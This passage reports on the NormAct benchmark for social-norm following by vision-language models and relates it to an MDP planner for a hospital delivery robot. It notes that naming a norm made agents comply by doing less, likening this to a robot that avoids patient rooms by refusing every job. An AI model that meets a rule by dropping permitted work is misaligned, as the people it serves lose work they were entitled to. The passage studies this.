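In the task most like the hospital's, a friend asks for help finding a ball in their house, and the ball is in someone's bedroom with the door open. The models followed the norm in 0.7% of trials (one in 150) without guidance and in 71.3% when given the specific norm.

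The scoring may make the first figure look worse than it should. The specific norm forbids entering "without permission", but the scoring rule counts every entry as a violation, even if the agent asks first. It also counts picking up any object as a violation in this task.

Two other tasks had no compliant trials without guidance. In one, the agent should put a mop back after cleaning the floor, and in the other it should wash a bowl after eating. Both norms require an action after the agent has reached its goal. An MDP has the same difficulty if it terminates too early. The hospital model ends at delivery, so a penalty for leaving a door open afterwards could never apply.

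Stating a norm can also make an agent worse at its task. In one task, the agent has to ask for directions without interrupting a conversation. Stating the specific norm raised compliance from 68.7% to 92.7%, but the share of trials in which the agent both complied and reached its goal fell from 56.0% to 42.7%. An agent can avoid interrupting by speaking to nobody, just as a delivery robot can avoid entering a patient's room by refusing every job.

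The researchers then tried other kinds of guidance with Gemini 3 Pro only. Five general norms retrieved from a large database raised compliance only from 21.6% to 24.5%. A written description of the relevant parts of the scene raised it to 67.1%, close to the 70.4% reached with the specific norm. This suggests that the model had trouble identifying which details of a scene mattered. However, some of the descriptions also hinted at the norm. For example, the one for the bedroom included an instruction to consider whether the agent should enter.

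### What this means for planners without a norm term

*NormAct* gives designers a reason to include norms in a planner rather than rely on a model's general knowledge. The three models it tested followed many more norms when told what the norms were, so much of their failure came from not applying norms they were able to follow. The exact rates may not apply to current robots, because the tasks were short and set in synthetic scenes, each model attempted each task only once per level of guidance, and all three models now have newer versions.

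The results don't show how often an MDP planner would break norms, because the three models have no explicit reward function or transition probabilities and do not calculate the value of each route. An MDP with a penalty of 5 for entering the patient room keeps the robot in the corridor on every routine delivery, as long as the robot knows that the room is occupied. Naming a norm in a prompt does not guarantee that a model will follow it.

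A robot could combine the two by using a vision-language model to identify the norm and an MDP to apply it. *NormAct* includes a small model that predicts which norm applies in a scene. Its predictions were right in 94% of the bedroom scenes, but Gemini 3 Pro, using those predictions, both followed the norm and reached the goal in only 16%. If the small model did equally well in the hospital, an MDP that added a penalty of 5 whenever the model predicted the patient-room norm would keep the robot out of occupied rooms on 94% of the routine deliveries that pass them.

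The benchmark cannot measure how often the small model would output a norm when none applies, because a norm applies in every scene. Each time the model misclassified an empty room as occupied, the robot would take the corridor and earn 6 points instead of 8.
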